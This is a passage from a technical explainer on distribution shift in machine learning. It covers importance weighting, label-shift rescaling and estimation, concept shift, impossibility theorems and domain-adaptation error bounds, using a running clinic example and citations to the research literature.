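Weighting tells the clinic that its error has risen, but it doesn't improve the predictions. A general result given by Xia and colleagues explains why. Suppose each example has a weight W, and a model flexible enough to fit any rule minimises the weighted loss. For input x, the probability it learns for label y is

p*(y|x) = E[W · 1(Y = y) | x] / E[W | x],

which is the share of the total weight at x that belongs to examples with label y. If W depends on x alone, it cancels, and what remains is P(y|x), exactly what the model would have learned without weights.

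The correction matters when the model is too simple to fit the rule everywhere. Suppose the clinic measures a blood marker that can be low, medium or high, and the chances of illness are 10%, 80% and 30% respectively. Its software can only predict "ill" at or above a chosen level. In the source, 40% of patients are low, 50% medium and 10% high, and the best cutoff is "medium or above", with an error of 21%. In the target, the shares are 40%, 10% and 50%. The old cutoff gives an error of 41%, while predicting "healthy" for everyone gives 27%.

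Weighted training finds the better of these two rules by giving medium patients a weight of 0.2 and high patients a weight of 5. The weights reduce the effective size of a sample of 1,000 to about 340. A model that could treat each level separately would learn from the unweighted source data to predict "ill" only at the medium level, and its target error would be 21%. If the developer has enough data to train this more flexible model, it is a better remedy than weighting.

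Experiments on real data support this. TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained once on a huge number of simulated datasets. Given a table of labelled rows and some new rows, it predicts the missing labels without further fitting. It can't weight the labelled rows, so Xia and colleagues built WeightedPFN, a version in which each labelled row's weight scales its influence on the prediction. They then removed records from 156 classification datasets. When the chance of removal depended only on the inputs, the unweighted model was slightly more accurate (83.68% against 83.52%). When it depended on the label, the weighted model was more accurate (79.33% against 75.84%).

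The gain came from combining the weights with extra training. Adding the weights to TabPFN-3.5 without the half-hour of further training on simulated tasks gave 75.58%, slightly worse than ignoring the weights. The experiment with selection by label was also easier than the clinic's problem in one respect, because the labels of the incomplete records were known and could be used to estimate the weights.

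Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *TabPFN* that an earlier version of the model, used without modification, can sometimes beat a method designed for covariate shift. This is not very surprising, because a flexible model needs no correction where it has enough source data.

### Where the weights break down

Only one input shifts at the clinic. If ten independent yes-or-no inputs each went from 50% to 80%, each example's weight would be the product of ten weights, and the average squared weight would be 1.36¹⁰ ≈ 21.6. A thousand weighted examples would then be worth about 46 unweighted ones. With twenty such inputs, they would be worth about two. We can avoid some of this loss by leaving out of the weights any input that affects neither the label nor the model's prediction.

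The average squared weight can even be infinite. For example, if an input such as a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour in the source and two hours in the target, the weight for a wait of x hours is ½e^(x/2). This grows so fast that a few very long waits can dominate the average, however many examples the developer collects.

Such source data still have some value. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, study nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to a new input. They measure how thinly the source covers the target by the values of γ for which ∫ q(x)/p(x)^γ dx is finite, where p and q are the source and target densities. For the waiting times, the integral is finite for any γ below ½.

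With one input and a rule that doesn't change too abruptly, the upper bound on squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3) without the shift. Under the shift, it shrinks as about n^(−1/3) if k is the same everywhere, and as about n^(−1/2) if the method uses fewer neighbours where source examples are rare. Halving the bound therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data without the shift, 8 times as much under the shift with a fixed k, and 4 times as much with a varying k.

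These corrections don't help if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. Zamolodtchikov and Hang point out that when the two have no inputs in common, the error from learning on source data alone stays above some constant, however large the sample. More often, only some of the target's inputs are missing from the source. Suppose a new testing device gives 10% of the clinic's patients an "unclear" result that no earlier patient had, and the model's error on the other 90% is 18%. The overall error could be anywhere from 16.2% to 26.2%, and no weighting of the old patients can narrow that range. Xia and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of entering the training data.

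Simulated shifts can hide this weakness. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents another tabular foundation model, simulates covariate shift by giving more weight to rows near a randomly chosen point. This leaves P(y|x) unchanged wherever the shifted data can occur, but it never produces a new kind of input, so a method that handles such shifts well may still fail on the "unclear" results.

### Rescaling the predictions under prior probability shift

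Under prior probability shift, P(x|y) stays the same, so Q(x, y)/P(x, y) reduces to a weight for each label, w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). When the outbreak ended, the share of the clinic's patients who were ill fell from 45% to 10%. The ill patients in the old data therefore get a weight of 0.10/0.45 ≈ 0.22 and the healthy ones 0.90/0.55 ≈ 1.64. Missed cases made up 5% of the old patients and false alarms 10%, so the weighted error is 0.05 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 1.64 ≈ 0.175, which is the error rate expected on the new patients.

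These weights, unlike those for covariate shift, change the best predictions. Bayes' theorem gives

Q(y|x) = P(x|y) Q(y) / Q(x) = P(y|x) · w(y) · P(x)/Q(x).

The last factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. This gives Lemberger and Panico's rescaling formula, which multiplies each old probability by its label's weight and then divides by the sum of these products.

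The formula for p*(y|x) gives the same answer if W depends only on the label. The developer can therefore either retrain the model with weighted examples or adjust the existing model's output, which usually takes much less computation.

For a patient who tests positive, the old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.178 for "ill" and 0.2 × 1.64 = 0.327 for "healthy". Dividing by their sum gives P(ill|positive) = 0.35. For a patient who tests negative, the correction lowers the probability of illness from 10% to 1.5%. Equivalently, the old model should predict "ill" only when its original probability is above 1.64/(1.64 + 0.22) = 0.88 instead of 0.5. Neither test result gives a probability that high, so the corrected model classifies everyone as healthy, and its error drops from 17.5% to 10%.

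### Finding the new label frequencies

All this assumes that the clinic knows the new illness rate. If it has only unlabelled test results, it can work the rate out from the old error table. The test still detects 88.9% of the ill and gives a false alarm for 18.2% of the healthy, so if q is the new share of ill patients, the share of positive tests must be

0.889q + 0.182(1 − q).

The clinic observes 25.25% positive tests. Solving for q gives (0.2525 − 0.1818)/0.7071 = 0.10.

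The black-box estimator, which Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends this to any number of labels and any classifier. It needs a table of how often the classifier predicted each label for each true label, measured on source examples held back from training, and the frequencies of its predictions on the target. At the clinic this gives two equations for the label weights:

0.40 · w(ill) + 0.10 · w(healthy) = 0.2525

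0.05 · w(ill) + 0.45 · w(healthy) = 0.7475.

The solution is again 0.22 and 1.64, and the developer can use these weights to retrain. The classifier's predictions must depend on the label strongly enough for the equations to have a unique solution, but the classifier doesn't have to be good. A weak classifier does make the estimates less precise. With 1,000 new patients and an exactly known error table, the clinic's estimate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the test came back positive for 50% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, the standard error would be about 16 points.

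The method can also produce impossible estimates. If the true illness rate were 1%, more than a quarter of samples of 1,000 patients would have fewer than 18.2% positive tests, which would make the estimated rate negative.

In 2002, Saerens and colleagues instead used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between guessing hidden labels and updating a model. Lemberger and Panico derive the method from the condition that the share of each label in the target must equal the average of the corrected probabilities for that label. Because the correction depends on these shares, the method starts from the source frequencies, rescales the predictions, takes their average as the new frequencies, and repeats.

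At the clinic, the method starts from an illness rate of 45%. The first round needs no rescaling, and the average prediction for the new patients is 0.2525 × 0.8 + 0.7475 × 0.1 = 27.7%. Rescaling the predictions to that rate and averaging again gives 20.1%, and the next round gives 16.4%. The estimate is 10.6% after ten rounds and settles at 10%. Because each round averages probabilities, the estimate can never go below zero.

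The two methods agree when the only input is a single yes-or-no test. With richer inputs, Saerens's method can use the difference between a prediction of 0.6 and one of 0.95, which a table of hard decisions does not record. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, cite earlier work in which Saerens's method often outperformed the black-box estimator.

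But Saerens's method needs accurate probabilities. Suppose the clinic's model is overconfident and gives 0.88 and 0.02 where the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. Its average prediction on the old patients is still 45%, so the average doesn't reveal the error. On the new patients, Saerens's method settles at 16.5% instead of 10%, while the black-box estimate doesn't change, because the hard decisions are the same. A developer who can't check the probabilities on held-out source data is safer using the error table.

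*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) describes a newer variant that updates the label frequencies after each example instead of after a pass through the whole target set. On two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it consistently beat the maximum-likelihood methods, including when the classifier's probabilities were calibrated in different ways.

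### Corrections for tabular foundation models

These old corrections have a new use with tabular foundation models. Such a model is never fitted to the user's data, so retraining it with label weights is awkward, but anyone can rescale its output. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested this with TabPFN-2.5 on 11 datasets. They gave the model labelled examples in which the rarer class made up 5% to 30%, then evaluated it on data with equal numbers of both classes.

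The rescaling formula implies that the model should then predict the rarer class whenever its probability exceeds that class's share of the labelled examples, rather than when it exceeds 0.5. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 71.0% to 79.3%, averaged over datasets, sample sizes and degrees of imbalance. Accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse rose from 44.6% to 72.9%. Discarding examples of the common class until the two classes were the same size worked nearly as well (77.9%), but repeating examples of the rarer class lowered accuracy to 62.1%.

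McDowell and colleagues' calibration test doesn't quite establish their claim that the uncorrected model is biased towards the majority class, because the test data were always balanced. If the rare class makes up 10% of the training data, a perfect model of that data would give an input equally typical of both classes a 0.1 probability of belonging to the rare class, but in balanced test data half of such inputs belong to it. Much of the apparent bias is therefore what prior probability shift would cause in any accurate model, which also explains why such a simple correction works so well.

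In that experiment the target frequencies were known in advance. Lee (2026) tries to correct for label shift without knowing them in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*. The method, DistPFN, reduces the influence of the label frequencies in the training table and gives more weight to the model's prediction for each row. In tests on more than 250 datasets, it substantially improved results under label shift and did little harm when there was no shift.

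Lee's method doesn't estimate the target frequencies, which Lee presents as an advantage over earlier methods. But without an estimate, the method can't detect which way the frequencies have moved. When the outbreak ended, the healthy majority became larger, so the correct adjustment was towards the majority class. A method that works by discounting the majority would probably push the clinic's predictions the wrong way.

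### The same test results, two illness rates

Suppose the clinic knows only that 80% of its patients now test positive. If this is a covariate shift, 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives are ill, as before, and the illness rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%. If it is a prior probability shift, the rate calculated from the error table is (0.80 − 0.182)/0.707 = 87%. The two estimates differ by more than 200 cases of illness per 1,000 patients. More test results wouldn't show which assumption is correct, since both fit the results perfectly.

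| Positive tests | Ill, assuming covariate shift | Ill, assuming prior probability shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | impossible |
| 25.25% | 27.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 80% | 66% | 87% |
| 95% | 76.5% | impossible |

Each extra percentage point of positive tests adds 0.7 points to the illness rate under covariate shift and 1.4 points under prior probability shift. Under covariate shift, the change begins in the test results, which only partly predict illness, so the illness rate moves less than the rate of positive tests. Under prior probability shift, the illness rate itself changes and the tests reflect only part of that change, so a small rise in positive tests implies a larger rise in illness. The first round of Saerens's method also gives the 27.7% in the table, so stopping after one round amounts to assuming covariate shift.

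The mistake can also affect treatment. When 80% of tests are positive, the clinic would classify patients who test negative as healthy under either assumption, though under prior probability shift 49% of them would be ill. At 81%, the share who would be ill passes one half, so the rescaled model classifies everyone as ill. If screening by local doctors caused the shift, however, 90% of the patients who test negative are healthy, and rescaling raises the clinic's error rate from 18% to 33%.

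Two rows of the table cannot result from a pure prior probability shift, because any mixture of ill and healthy patients would produce between 18.2% and 88.9% positive tests.

### Estimating label frequencies under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the target label frequencies can be estimated by averaging the source model's probabilities over the target inputs. Tasche points out that, in practice, this requires the probabilities to be well calibrated and accurate in the region where the target inputs lie, even if the source had few examples there. Importance weighting can reduce inaccuracy in that region but makes the procedure much more complicated.

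Reducing the inputs to a yes-or-no decision, as the error-table method does, works under prior probability shift but generally not under covariate shift. A developer who tried it under covariate shift would find out how often each decision was right in the source and apply those rates to the decisions in the target. The rates may differ in the target even if the relationship between the full inputs and the labels is unchanged, as with the clinic's weak and strong positives.

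Tasche gives an example with one numerical input. In the source, 30% of cases are in class 1, with inputs that follow a bell curve centred on 1.5, and the rest follow one centred on 0, both with a variance of 1. The target inputs follow a somewhat wider bell curve centred on 2.5, and P(y|x) stays the same. Averaging the true probabilities over the target puts 76% of cases in class 1. The best source classifier predicts class 1 for inputs above about 1.31. In the source, 72% of cases above this threshold are in class 1. In the target, 84% of cases are above it, and the shortcut gives an estimate of only 63% for class 1. The estimate is too low because most source cases above the threshold are just above it, where class 1 is only slightly more likely, while many target cases are far above it. Tasche's plot of the estimates shows that moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem.

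He then proves that the shortcut is safe for every covariate shift within the source's support only if the reduced information is sufficient, meaning that it predicts the label as well as the full inputs do. A yes-or-no decision almost never meets that condition. Under covariate shift, the developer therefore needs accurate probabilities for the full inputs, whereas under prior probability shift a crude classifier is enough if its error rates are known.

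### Both kinds at once

Real changes may combine the two. A hospital might see more cases of a disease and also more elderly patients. The natural way to write such a shift is

Q(x, y) = h(x) · w(y) · P(x, y),

with one factor for the inputs and another for the labels. Without further conditions the two factors can't be separated using unlabelled data. The clinic's 80% shows why: h = 1.6 and 0.4 with no change in w explains it completely, and so does w = 1.94 and 0.23 with no change in h.

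Lang and Liu add conditions that make the problem solvable. They assume that the density of each input x changes by the same factor, h(x) = Q(x|y)/P(x|y), in every class. Their motivating example is that COVID-19 changed the symptoms of patients with a given disease. Every class must also occur in the target, and no class's input distribution may be a weighted combination of the others. Multiplying any class's old input distribution by h must also give probabilities that add up to 1.

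Under these assumptions h(x) cancels out of Q(y|x), so the ordinary rescaling formula still applies. h(x) also contributes a separate term to the log-likelihood, so the developer can estimate the label frequencies without estimating h. However, the old error table is no longer reliable, because the distribution of inputs within each class has changed.

Because probabilities must add up to 1, the assumption excludes the clinic's screening case, where h values of 1.6 and 0.4 would make the probabilities of the two test results among the ill add up to 1.47. With a single yes-or-no test, the only h that works for both the ill and the healthy is 1, which leaves only ordinary prior probability shift. The assumption allows more only when the inputs can take more values than there are classes, and even then it excludes any covariate shift that changes the label frequencies by itself.

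Published statistics from the target can supply some of the missing information. In *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift*, Huang, Qin and Huang (2026) combine individual records from one study with summary figures from another, using a model of the density ratio that covers both covariate shift and prior probability shift. They find that averages of the inputs within each outcome group, such as the mean age of the ill and of the healthy, usually improve the estimates more than average outcomes within groups defined by the inputs. Such figures contain label information, but no new labels are needed because someone else has already collected it.

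Another approach, test-time adaptation, adapts the model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. According to *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), methods designed for changes in the inputs often lose a lot of accuracy when the label frequencies change too. The paper proposes a module that learns which classes the model tends to confuse and adjusts the predictions accordingly. *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation* (2026) addresses both changes in tabular data without access to the training examples or their label frequencies. Such methods still rely on assumptions about how the data have changed.

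## Concept shift: when the rule linking inputs to labels changes

When neither P(y|x) nor P(x|y) stays the same, importance weighting and rescaling both fail, and the developer needs new labels to learn how inputs now map to labels. This rule can change for several reasons, and how the developer can respond depends on the reason.

### How the rule changes

One cause is a variable that affects the label but that nobody recorded. Suppose y depends on the recorded input x and on a hidden variable c. Averaging over c gives

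P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c) · P(c|x), summed over all values of c.

Even if P(y|x, c) never changes, P(y|x) can change when P(c|x) does. If c is either 0 or 1, the change in P(y|x) equals the change in P(c=1|x) multiplied by the difference P(y|x, c=1) − P(y|x, c=0).

Let c be the patient's age, which the clinic doesn't record. Among patients who test positive, 90% of the older ones and 40% of the younger ones are ill. If 20% of the positives are young, P(ill|positive) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, the figure in the old data. Then a university opens nearby and the young make up 60% of the positives. P(ill|positive) falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, although the probability that a patient of a given age who tests positive is ill hasn't changed. No mix of ages can take P(ill|positive) below 0.4, the rate for younger patients, so a fall to 0.3 must have some other cause.

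A change of definition has no such limits. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, mentions diagnostic criteria for mental illness and job titles as labels whose meaning changes over time. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, worked with hospital discharge notes from 2008 to 2019, when the notes' disease codes changed from one international classification (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10). They converted the old codes with a standard mapping tool, which makes the label names consistent but can't guarantee that coders applied them in the same way.

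People may also change their behaviour in response to the model. In the textbook's hypothetical example, a lender learns from its model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords. If half of the applicants wore Oxfords before and 90% of that half repaid, compared with 70% of the rest, P(repay|Oxfords) drops from 90% to 80%, even though nobody's finances have changed.

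Concept shift can also occur when the way inputs are measured changes, as when a traffic camera's lens wears out. If a clinic switches to a cheaper test that misses more ill patients, for example, P(ill|positive) might fall from 0.80 to 0.76 and P(ill|negative) might rise from 0.10 to 0.23.

Finally, an adversary may change the rule on purpose. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 emails without suspicious words are spam, and a filter catches another 900 spam emails because they contain such words. If the spammers reword those 900 to avoid such words, 1,000 of the 1,900 emails without suspicious words are spam, and the share rises from 10% to 53%. Spammers also keep looking for messages that the filter gets wrong, so the change tends to increase the filter's errors.

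Shoes, lenses and reworded spam also change P(x), so they fall outside Moreno-Torres and colleagues' strict definition of concept shift. In practice this helps the operator, who can at least see that the inputs have changed.

### The case for blaming hidden variables

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden variables underlie much of the trouble models have in new environments. A hidden variable that acts only on the inputs produces covariate shift when the inputs cause the label. One that acts only on the label produces prior probability shift when the label causes the inputs. The paper focuses on hidden confounders, which influence both the inputs and the label and can shift P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) at once. In its example, a model uses household data to predict who receives food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, and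 state economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the stamps.

In a simulation, the outcome rose with the input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope (Simpson's paradox). Giving the model the mean, spread and quantiles of each environment's inputs corrected the direction. Adding a proxy (a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden variable) improved the predictions further.

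They use this to explain two awkward findings about real data. Ordinary training on pooled data often beats methods that look for relationships that hold everywhere, and inputs that don't cause the label still help in new environments. On benchmark datasets on topics such as benefits, income and hospital readmission, XGBoost (a widely used method based on decision trees) averaged 77.0% accuracy in unfamiliar environments. IRM and VREx, which look for stable relationships, averaged 64.9% and 63.1%. When XGBoost could use only the inputs judged to be causes of the label, its accuracy fell to 69.9%. These are averages over random settings rather than tuned ones, so they may understate how well the methods that are more sensitive to their settings can perform.

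The evidence that confounding is the cause is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer it from differences in all four distributions between environments, but a new definition combined with a new population would change all four too. Their measurements also don't reliably show how large the concept shift is. They measure the information that the environment adds about the label once the inputs are known, which can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label, yet they report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets.

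Their central proposition is also flawed, because it implies that under hidden confounding, a model can't carry more information about the label than its inputs provide within each environment. Suppose nearly everyone in one town is ill, nearly everyone in another is healthy, and positive tests are more common in the first. The test adds almost no information within either town, but a positive result is a useful sign of illness when the two towns are combined. The clinic's missing ages still support the practical advice to record more variables, which doesn't depend on the proposition.

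### Error that new labels can remove, and error they can't

After the university opens, the model is wrong for 40% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, so its error rises from 15% to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%. Retraining on new diagnoses would not reduce this error. Since 60% of patients who test positive are ill, "ill" is still the better prediction for them, and no classifier that uses only the test result can do better than 25%. Recording age would help, because the clinic could then predict "healthy" for young patients who test positive. If 10% of the negatives are ill at every age, the error would drop to 19%. With age as an input, the shift is only a covariate shift.

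Under the narrower definition of the disease, where P(ill|positive) is 0.3, the old model's error is 40%, while predicting "healthy" for everybody gives an error of 20%. Retraining can therefore remove 20 of the 25 points of extra error, but not the other 5.

There is a general formula for the recoverable part. With two labels, write q(x) for the target probability of one of them and h* for the target's Bayes classifier. Then

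R_Q(h) − R_Q(h*) = Σ Q(x) · |2q(x) − 1|, summed over the inputs where h and h* disagree.

For the narrower definition, this is 0.5 × |0.6 − 1| = 0.20. If P(ill|positive) had fallen only to 0.49, the best prediction would still have switched to "healthy", but retraining would have gained just one percentage point.

A shift can also leave both the error and the best decisions unchanged. If P(ill|positive) falls to 0.7 and P(ill|negative) falls to zero, the model is still wrong for 15% of patients. But its calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, gets worse, because it predicts that 45% of patients are ill when only 35% are. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves. A doctor who treats only patients with a risk above 75% would treat every patient who tests positive, when she should now treat none.

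| Change at the clinic | P(ill\|positive) | P(ill\|negative) | Old model's error | Lowest possible error | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| More young patients | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Cheaper test | 0.76 | 0.23 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 0 |
| Narrower definition | 0.30 | 0.10 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Probabilities only | 0.70 | 0.00 | 15% | 15% | 0 |

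A drop in a model's score is therefore a poor guide to what retraining would gain, and the drop can also be small when the gain would be large. Liu and colleagues trained a model on early discharge notes and measured its micro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predicted codes that are right with the share of true codes the model finds. The model scored 59.3 on notes from its own period and 52.9 on later ones, a drop of about 6 points. A model trained on the later notes scored 76.7 on them, about 24 points higher than the old model. Not all of that gap is concept shift, since medical practice and the frequency of diseases may have changed as well.

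### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the change

If P(x) stays fixed, no method can distinguish the harmless rows of that table from the harmful one using the inputs alone, and this can be proved.

Take any distribution Q(x) of target inputs and any function q(x) between 0 and 1. In target A, an input x has label 1 with probability q(x). In target B, it has label 1 with probability 1 − q(x). A learning method receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. These data have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so the method produces the same classifier h (or, if it makes random choices, the same mix of classifiers). If h is wrong at x with probability r in target A, it is wrong there with probability 1 − r in target B. Averaging over the inputs gives

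R_A(h) + R_B(h) = 1.

At least one of the two errors is therefore 50% or more, no matter how many unlabelled inputs the method receives or how it uses them. At the clinic, the old model's error is 15% if nothing has changed and 85% if every diagnosis has been reversed. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the same point with an example where all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats".

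Nobody expects a complete reversal, of course, but the narrower definition of the disease is just as invisible in the test results.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might let a developer use source data to learn a classifier that works on target data: that P(y|x) stays the same, that the source and target inputs are hard to tell apart, and that some classifier in the chosen class does well on both. The last two together are enough, but neither is enough without the other, even if P(y|x) stays the same. In one of their constructions, the source inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny step, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples, labelled either all 0 or all 1. A simple classifier can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, but they have no point in common, so assuming that P(y|x)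 stays the same does not constrain the target labels.

They also show how importance weighting can backfire. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The model can only choose a cutoff, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, while weighting moves it to 1. Weighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to 0. The developer has no target labels, so the available data are the same in both cases.

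*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) states that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions together leave a single possible Q(y|x). *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which the label keeps a stable relationship with one of two features, but no amount of source labels and target inputs can show which one.

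Some drift detectors work without labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) presents a method that "can vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)" by taking the classifier into account, so as to ignore input changes that don't affect it. Any detector that works without labels raises the alarm equally often in targets A and B. It can succeed only when the rule and the relevant inputs change together, as they do when spammers reword their messages. That may happen often enough to make such a detector useful, but it is an assumption that the inputs can't confirm.

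Prediction sets are more cautious, since they list every label that remains plausible, but they have the same problem. A clinic could always be right by answering "ill or healthy", but that answer would be useless. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study sets that must include the true label for, say, 90% of the cases in each class. They construct two targets that have the same inputs but need different thresholds for including a label. Without target labels, any rule that meets the requirement on both targets has to give needlessly large sets on one of them. The result doesn't apply under covariate shift or label shift, where an assumption ties the target to the source.

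Their method works for any shift when target labels are available, but it needs enough of them to set a useful threshold. For two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 42 labelled target cases from each class. Once some target labels are available, unlabelled data become useful again. In simulations with P(x) fixed, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that adding predictions for unlabelled cases made a test for a changed P(y|x) significantly more powerful.

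### Bounds on the target error

Even if nobody can calculate the target error without labels, it might be possible to say how bad it could get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. For any classifier h in a chosen class,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D + λ.

Here D measures the change in the inputs. Each pair of classifiers in the class disagrees on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and D is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs. The joint error λ is the smallest value of R_P(h′) + R_Q(h′) that any classifier h′ in the class achieves.

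To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most D more than the share of source inputs on which they disagree. The source share is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D, but a useful guarantee requires many of them. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 (a standard measure of flexibility) and 10,000 inputs from each side, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating the joint error λ requires target labels, and concept shift affects the bound through λ. Under the narrower definition of the disease, D is zero because the test results haven't changed. The best joint classifier still predicts from the test result,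 so λ = 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 and the bound is 70%, against an actual error of 40%. Even if nothing changes, λ is 0.30 and the bound is 45%, because λ counts the unavoidable errors twice.

The bound encouraged a popular strategy, which is to train a neural network so that its representations of source and target inputs look alike while the source error stays low. A representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an input and uses to make its prediction. This strategy keeps the first two terms of the bound small, but Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how it can fail. In their example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. A representation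 that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes the two sets match perfectly on the interval from 0 to 1. But every point then has opposite labels in source and target, as in the impossibility proof, so the source and target errors of any classifier add up to 100%.

To make the danger visible, Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a direct measure of the change in the rule. Writing f_P(x) and f_Q(x) for the probability of label 1 in source and target, their bound is

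R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D′ + min{ E_P|f_P − f_Q|, E_Q|f_P − f_Q| },

where D′ is a distance between the inputs similar to D, and E_P and E_Q are averages over source and target inputs. For the narrower definition, the last term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the bound is 40%, exactly the model's error. The term wasn't wholly new. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had it in their first theorem, with a cruder distance for the inputs, but they expected the difference in labelling to be small in practice and concentrated on the inputs.

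Zhao and colleagues state the bound for any class of functions, but it fails for some classes. One example is a class that contains only "call everyone healthy". Local doctors' screening raises this classifier's error from 45% to 66%, yet D′ is zero because the class has no two members that could disagree, and the last term is zero because P(y|x) hasn't changed. The bound would therefore be 45%, which is below the actual error. The bound holds if f_P and f_Q belong to the class, or if D′ takes account of every possible set of inputs.

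They also prove a lower bound for methods that align representations:

R_P(h) + R_Q(h) ≥ ½ [d(labels) − d(representations)]²,

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. Each d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If illness falls from 45% to 10% and the representations match perfectly, the two errors must add up to at least 5.9%. A simpler argument gives a much stronger result here. With matching representations the model predicts "ill" for the same share of patients in both periods, and that share can't be close to both 45% and 10%, so the two errors add up to at least 35%. When the label frequencies are equal, both arguments give zero, although the example with the two intervals shows that the errors can still add up to 100%.

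*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. But the theorem shows only that the minimum error rises as the alignment improves, and the actual error may already be well above that minimum. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments with images of digits, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then declined while source accuracy kept improving, as one would expect if the theorem mattered in practice.

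### Inputs that occur on only one side

Any measure that compares f_P(x) with f_Q(x) has a gap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, by Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia, points out that P(y|x) has no definite value at inputs that never occur under P. For the 10% of patients who get an "unclear" result from the clinic's new testing device, any old probability of illness from 0 to 1 fits the old distribution equally well. If half of these patients are ill, they contribute anything from 0 to 0.05 to E_Q|f_P − f_Q|, depending on an arbitrary choice of f_P.

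In this case the average over source inputs, E_P|f_P − f_Q|, is still well defined, because positive and negative results still occur. When each side has inputs that the other lacks, both averages are arbitrary, as in the example with the two intervals. Zhao and colleagues give the difference between the labelling rules there as ½, which is correct if each rule's formula also applies on the other interval. Other extensions would fit the data just as well and give anything from 0 to 1.

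*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that overlap becomes less likely as the number of input variables grows, which makes the problem worse. Two hospitals may never see two patients with identical records, let alone identical scans. Comparing the rules therefore requires assuming that similar inputs can stand in for each other.

Chen and Xia build that assumption into their definitions with optimal transport, which finds the plan for moving probability from source inputs to target inputs that minimizes the total distance moved. Their measure of covariate shift, S_cov, is this total, with each distance weighted by the amount of probability moved. The plan also pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs, and their measure of concept shift, S_cpt, is the average difference between the label distributions of the paired inputs. A small penalty, with weight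 β, makes the best plan unique. Because the plan pairs only inputs that occur, both measures are defined with or without overlap.

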